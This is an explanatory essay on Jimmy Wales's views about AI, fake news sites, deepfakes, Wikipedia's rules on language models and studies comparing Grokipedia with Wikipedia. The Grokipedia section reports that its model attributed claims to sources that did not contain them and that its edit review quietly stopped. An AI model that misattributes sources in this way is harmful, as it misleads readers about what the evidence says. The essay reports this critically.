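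A fake story about a papal endorsement would be hard to believe even on a site with 4,000 pages, so a more mundane falsehood is more likely to deceive people. Wales thinks fakes are harder to spot in foreign media. He doubts that anyone would get far trying to fool English speakers about English-language news or Germans about German news. But he admits that he doesn't know which Thai newspapers are the best, or whether a given site is new or old. If a fake Thai site carried a small, believable falsehood, he couldn't detect it from either the story or the site. He says editors will have to be more diligent. They can also ask colleagues who know the country, since Wikipedia operates in more than 300 languages. Ordinary readers usually have nobody to ask, and Wales told Rosenbaum that fake sites "will fool a lot of people".

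NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, had identified 49 AI-made news sites in May 2023 and more than 1,200 by May 2025. Many have no political aim and publish filler to earn advertising money, and the count does not measure how many people read them. The fake pope story spread well enough from a site with four pages, because few people look around a website before sharing a headline. AI may therefore do more to help a fake story withstand checking than to help it spread.

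### Deepfakes

Wales discussed deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) in an interview recorded on June 10, 2026, and published as The Wall Street Journal's *Wikipedia Founder Jimmy Wales on AI, Misinformation and Rebuilding Trust* (2026). Part of his concern was that people may doubt real video, the reverse of his concern about fake websites. Gordoni's *Wikipedia Co-Founder Rings Warning Bell on AI* quotes him as saying of video, "People assume it is false". If they do, a politician caught on camera can call the recording a fake.

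He can't mean that everyone is suspicious, since deepfakes still fool some people, but the suspicion is understandable. Gordoni cites a figure from the security company DigiCert that people in controlled studies correctly identify AI-generated images about 62% of the time, not much better than chance. Viewers who can't tell whether footage is real have to decide whether to trust its publisher, which is the subject of Wales's rules of trust.

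### AI as a learning tool

Despite this, Wales told DiResta that he uses language models "all the time for fun". In BBC Science Focus's *The man who built Wikipedia explains its biggest threats*, he said that forty years ago he would have expected the first AI that could write English to be boring and factual, but he finds it rather bad at repeating facts and surprisingly good at brainstorming. According to NDTV, he also praised AI's potential across languages at a summit in India in February 2026.

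Thoma asked Wales whether ready-made answers make people passive. Wales said AI makes him more active, because he can question it and go deeper where he would once have just read a travel article. He programs as a hobby, by his own account not very well, and asks AI to explain the concepts. He conceded that not everyone will use it this way, and his evidence is his own experience. Errors are also easier to notice in programming, because faulty code often fails to run. A beginner reading about an obscure battle has no such check, and is least able to spot errors on the kind of topic where the model is most likely to make them.

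Experienced people can be misled too. In 2025 Wales used ChatGPT to help review a Wikipedia article and thought the result could be useful, but other editors pointed out that it was full of mistakes, according to 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI*.

Wales also welcomes the use of Wikipedia to train AI. Wikipedia's license allows anyone to copy it for free, and he said on the RBC podcast that "the world is better off if LLMs have read Wikipedia". He likes to joke that a model trained only on X would be angry and stupid. But he objects to the cost of serving millions of automated requests, and he told AFP that AI companies should "pay their fair share".

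Wales worries about what models learn from Wikipedia. He told BBC Science Focus that Wikipedia and Reddit are the two largest sources of training data for most models, according to statistics he has seen. Both are heavily male-dominated, so careless developers could reinforce the sites' biases. Errors can spread the same way. If an invented book gets past Wikipedia's editors, the next model may learn about it there.

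## The case for transparent human sourcing

Wales thinks readers have better grounds to trust people who choose and check sources in public than to trust a machine. He has not set this out as a formal argument, but he states most of its steps in interviews. Those marked "supplied" are steps the argument needs but he does not state.

1. Software can now produce plausible text very cheaply. (Wales)
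2. Readers often cannot tell from the text alone whether it is true. (Wales)
3. They therefore need visible sources, a visible process and someone who answers for the result. (Wales)
4. Enough people use these things to catch most serious errors. (Supplied)
5. Open human editing, as on Wikipedia, provides all three. (Wales)
6. Generative AI does not provide them, and cannot easily be made to. (Wales states the first half; the second is supplied.)

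The invented German books and AI-made news sites support the first two steps. The later ones are easier to dispute.

### How Wikipedia handles a disputed claim

Suppose an editor adds to a mayor's biography that she once paid a fine for tax evasion, and cites a newspaper. The claim appears at once, and the edit history records which account added it. A second editor reads the newspaper story and finds that it mentions an investigation but no fine. He undoes the edit and explains why in a short note. If the first editor disagrees, she can argue for the claim on the talk page, where others read the same story and debate what Wikipedia's rules allow. They might agree to mention the investigation. If the first editor keeps restoring the claim about the fine, an administrator can block her.

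This works well when one side has misread a source, but it is much harder when both sides have sources and disagree about how much weight they deserve. In November 2025 Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide" described Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" without attributing the view to anyone. According to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025), Wales objected on the talk page that the claim was "highly contested". He wanted the article to report that various governments, NGOs and legal bodies had described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025) reports that he called the issue "non-negotiable", though he said he was speaking only for himself. Administrators then temporarily locked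 the article against editing.

In *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, Wilmot (2026) describes the uproar that followed. Editors had already spent a lot of time weighing the evidence. One told Wales to "show your homework and argue your position", and added that Wales was "just an editor". This is partly how Wales says the site should work, since being a co-founder gave him no power to impose his wording. But he had told CNN that the entry was one of the worst he had seen in a long time. An open process can follow its own rules and still produce an article that Wales, its best-known defender, considers biased.

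### Accountability and gatekeeping

Wales prefers accountability, where people publish first and then have to defend what they wrote, to gatekeeping, where someone decides beforehand what may appear. He told DiResta about a dinner in Russia, before the war in Ukraine, with the editor-in-chief of a major magazine. The man boasted that he could make Wikipedia say anything by paying a few of its editors $100 each. Wales replied that other Wikipedia editors would ask them for a source. The editor-in-chief, though, could print whatever he liked in his own magazine, and the government could probably force him to print what it wanted. A gatekeeper gives outsiders one person to bribe or threaten. Wales says Wikipedia has refused a standing offer from China to unblock the site if a Chinese university could manage its content.

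The drawback is that false claims stay up until somebody notices them. In 2005 the journalist John Seigenthaler found a serious error that had been in his Wikipedia entry for about four months. Wales fixed it as soon as Seigenthaler contacted him, but Seigenthaler still wrote a scathing column about Wikipedia in USA Today. A gatekeeper might well have stopped the error. Wikipedia does some gatekeeping itself, as the lock on the Gaza article shows.

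Wales thinks accountability also protects Wikipedia from large numbers of fake accounts. On a social network, 10,000 bots repeating a message can make it look popular. Wikipedia's editors sometimes hold a straw poll on an article, but they call it a "not-vote" because they are supposed to weigh arguments based on policy. Repeating an argument gives it no extra weight, and editors will probably block a hundred unfamiliar accounts that all make the same one at once.

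This defense depends on the bots being crude. Someone could now use a language model to give each account a different argument, with citations, and editors would have to read them all. Wikipedia's information page on large language models lets editors strike out or hide comments only when a model has obviously written them. An attacker may not need many accounts, either. DiResta described attempts to change "Ukrainian" to "Russian" in a writer's biography, a small edit that can escape notice on a quiet page. Wales accepts that people use fake accounts on Wikipedia, but thinks the culprit is more often a single troll than a government.

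### Fact-checkers, Community Notes and newspapers

Wales was not very unhappy when Facebook ended its fact-checking program in the United States in 2025. He told DiResta that the fact-checkers mostly did a good job, but that people did not trust their process because it was too top-down and not transparent enough. The criticism about transparency is a little unfair, because PolitiFact, one of Facebook's partners, signs its articles and lists its sources, while most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms. His complaint makes more sense as one about participation, because ordinary users had no part in the decisions.

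He prefers Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, and contributes to it himself. He says he often rejects notes attacking posts he strongly disagrees with, because the notes argue with an opinion instead of correcting a fact. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. That makes it harder for one side to take over, but many notes never appear because the two sides do not agree. Community Notes also counts ratings, while Wikipedia is supposed to weigh arguments, a difference Wales does not discuss.

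DiResta told Wales about research suggesting that AI can draft notes in neutral language that both sides accept, while people still vote on them. Wales had not seen the research but found it plausible, and he liked the idea of AI making suggestions for people to judge.

Wales would also like newspapers to admit their doubts. He jokes that The New York Times should sometimes put a note above a story saying that the newsroom had a big fight about it and that a couple of journalists think the evidence is too thin. Readers would learn something useful from such a note, but reporters might stop raising objections if they expected them to appear in print. Wales offers no example of a newspaper that has tried this.

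### AI as an assistant to editors

Wales wants AI to do the tedious parts of editing. A French Wikipedian told him that her hobby was finding dead links in old articles and replacing them with working sources. He suggested that a program could find each dead link, and a language model could read the sentence the link had supported, search the usual publications and propose a replacement. She would still decide whether the new source supported the sentence, which was the part she enjoyed. He also wants AI to compare articles on the same subject in different languages and point out large differences for people to investigate. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) describes a similar choice by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to use AI to support editors and readers instead of generating content.

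The volunteers have set strict limits. A guideline of November 24, 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), told editors not to use language models to write new articles from scratch. On March 20, 2026, after complaints about AI text had begun to overwhelm them, they accepted a much broader ban, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits editors from using them to generate or rewrite article content. It makes two exceptions:

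- Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, and may use some of them after checking that the model has added no content of its own.
- They may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under a separate guideline.

The information page limits the first exception to spelling, punctuation and very small changes of style. It also allows indirect uses, such as asking a model to find contradictions in a long article. Wales's tool for dead links would fit these rules, because the model would not write any of the article. The German Wikipedia's ban also has exceptions, for machine translation, error detection and research, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

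The ban is in tension with Wales's comment to Thoma that AI use is hard to detect and what matters is the quality of the work. The information page is stricter. Once editors are reasonably certain that a model wrote a passage, they can act against it without finding a specific error, and whoever wants to keep it has to show that it meets Wikipedia's standards. This saves volunteers from checking a page of text that took someone ten seconds to generate, but it also means editors may remove accurate text because of where it came from. The guideline does require more evidence than writing style before anyone punishes an editor, since some people naturally write like a language model.

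### Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) reports Musk's promise that it would "exceed Wikipedia by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". Musk also argues that it can be more neutral. Wales objects that outsiders cannot see Grokipedia's data or instructions. He also told Thoma that it seems to follow some of Musk's "rather unusual" political views.

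Much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found that many of its first articles closely resembled Wikipedia's and that some passages were identical. They also found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer and had many more citations, but that it had largely dropped Wikipedia's limits on which sources to use. Its sources include the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars, according to DiResta. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compares the two encyclopedias' versions of heavily edited Wikipedia articles. The published version, which covers 17,790 pairs, found fewer references per 1,000 words in Grokipedia, according to Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*. Both findings can be true because a much longer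 article can have more references in total but fewer per 1,000 words.

These comparisons may be out of date. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, found that the average Grokipedia article in their sample had shrunk from about 15,500 words to 6,500 in a later version. They asked four AI models, including Grok, to judge the neutrality of both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Their ratings varied widely, with DeepSeek calling 86.9% of all the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. But all four found more bias in Grokipedia, even Grok, though it found only a small difference. The researchers used a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's, which could have favored Wikipedia, but the results changed little when they repeated a sample of the ratings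 without it.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians, using a language classifier to estimate whether each sentence's writer supported conservatives or liberals. In 89% of the Republican biographies they examined in February 2026, Grokipedia's version sounded more conservative than Wikipedia's. For Democrats the figure was 53%, and the average slant was nearly the same in both encyclopedias.

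They then compared these shifts with the politicians' voting records in Congress, scored from roughly −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The average shift to the right was 0.067 + 0.227 × the politician's score. A Democrat at −0.3 would hardly move, while a Republican at 0.5 would move right by about 0.18, and the most liberal Democrats would move left. So Grokipedia makes politicians at both ends sound more extreme, on top of a general shift to the right.

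This only partly supports Wales's charge that Grokipedia reflects Musk's politics. Koch and Posztos found no extra slant toward Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. They suggest the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The classifier also cannot reliably tell an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's position. Still, none of these studies supports Musk's claim that Grokipedia is more neutral.

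DiResta has tried to correct Grokipedia herself. She found the first half of her entry quite good, with details from old interviews that most people would never find. The section on controversies relied on a congressional report she considers false, and attributed claims to sources that did not contain them. Grokipedia had no talk page, so she complained through a suggestion box. About two and a half weeks later, after she had written about the problem in The Atlantic, the model corrected the entry. She could read its reasoning, which compared her complaint with the source and concluded that she was right. The new text no longer included the false claim, though she thought it was long and rambling.

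In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing suggested edits. ThePrint reports that it had once resolved most of them within minutes, but had approved or rejected none since about April 24. As far as the researchers could tell, no entry had changed in more than three months. Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its errors can reach people who never visit it.

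### Whether AI could meet Wales's standard

Wales objects mostly to secrecy, which a company could end. xAI could publish Grok's training data, its instructions and a full log of its edits. Hardly anyone could read that much data, and the reasoning a model displays may not describe how it produced its answer. But a human editor's stated reasons can be unreliable too. Wikipedia addresses this by having other people compare an edit with its source, and they could check a machine's edit the same way.

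It is less clear who would be accountable for what an AI encyclopedia publishes. Most Wikipedia editors are anonymous, so for them accountability means having an account with a public record, replying to objections and risking a block. A model can generate a reply, but it faces no consequences for its mistakes, and when Grokipedia's reviews stopped, there was no community of editors to restart them. Wikipedia's existing rules for bots might work here. They allow approved bots to edit, with a human operator responsible for each one, and Wales expects some editors to use AI bots with the community's approval. An AI encyclopedia run this way could plausibly meet his standard, but it would need many of the people Musk hoped to do without.

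### Whether readers check

The argument assumes that somebody uses the sources, but few readers do. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi et al., 2020) found that only about one page view in 300 led to a click on a reference. This doesn't defeat Wales's argument, because a few careful editors can protect everyone else, but it means that readers mostly trust other people to check the sources.

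Citations can also make people trust an answer that the sources don't support. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. People trusted the answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, and trusted them less if they checked the citations. An AI system can therefore gain much of the trust that visible sources bring without choosing good ones.

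There is better evidence that people value human authorship. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. This supports Wales's view that readers want a person behind a text, but it also suggests that following his rule about transparency can reduce trust. The experiments do not show that human text is more accurate.

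Wikipedia is also less purely human than the argument assumes. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024), detectors set to flag only 1% of older articles flagged more than 5% of new English articles from August 2024. The figure predates the ban, under which editors can remove only the AI text they recognize.

### Charges of bias

Critics including Musk and Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, say the site leans left. Some evidence supports this. Vlahos and colleagues found that Wikipedia favored socially liberal politicians, and they cite earlier research that found a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-center public figures with more negative sentiment. Koch and Posztos cite a study finding that Wikipedia articles with more revisions show less bias, which suggests that open editing helps.

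Transparency may not help enough on the most bitterly disputed subjects. In *How Wikipedia Rewrote Zionism*, Zlochin (2026) argues that editors have replaced four-fifths of the article on Zionism since October 2023, and that the article now misrepresents historians it cites, including Benny Morris. If so, heavy editing made the article worse. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article and names its sources, which helped Zlochin find the alleged distortion but did not prevent it.

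Wales admits that Wikipedia is biased in places. He told DiResta that editors must be careful not to cherry-pick sources, but that it would be irresponsible to treat a social media influencer as equal to a medical journal. In his view, many of the new low-quality outlets happen to be right-wing, and he suggests that conservative billionaires who dislike the state of the culture should pay for good journalism. That would help if the problem is a shortage of good conservative sources, but not if editors misread the sources they already have, as Zlochin alleges.

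Wales also concedes that outsiders find talk pages hard to interpret. All the voices look equal, so a journalist cannot easily tell a respected editor from one of the "same two trolls" who complain about everything. After he used his own talk page to suggest some uses for AI, he says, editors had mixed feelings, but news stories presented their reaction as a revolt. Although anyone can read these discussions, understanding them takes experience, so most readers rely on editors to follow the process for them, as they do with the sources.

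### Fewer readers and fewer newspapers

Those editors mostly start out as readers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia's pages had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier, and it partly blamed search engines that answer questions directly. Someone who gets Wikipedia's information from a chatbot never sees the edit button or a request for money. Wales expects this to get worse as people send AI agents to read for them, since an agent might open fifty articles while its owner sees none. He thinks people like Wikipedia as much as ever but visit less because search engines show it to them less often. In response, he wants editors to be much more welcoming to newcomers, which would be good for the site anyway but can't reach people who never visit it.

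The supply of sources is shrinking too. Wales told Thoma that in many places it is easier to write about a city in 1975, when it had a local newspaper, than about the same city today. Wikipedia's verifiability rule makes this a serious problem, because editors cannot include what no reliable source has published, even if they know it is true. An AI encyclopedia faces the same shortage and may make up what is missing. WikiTribune was partly an attempt to produce new reporting, and it failed. Wales says he does not yet have a solution.
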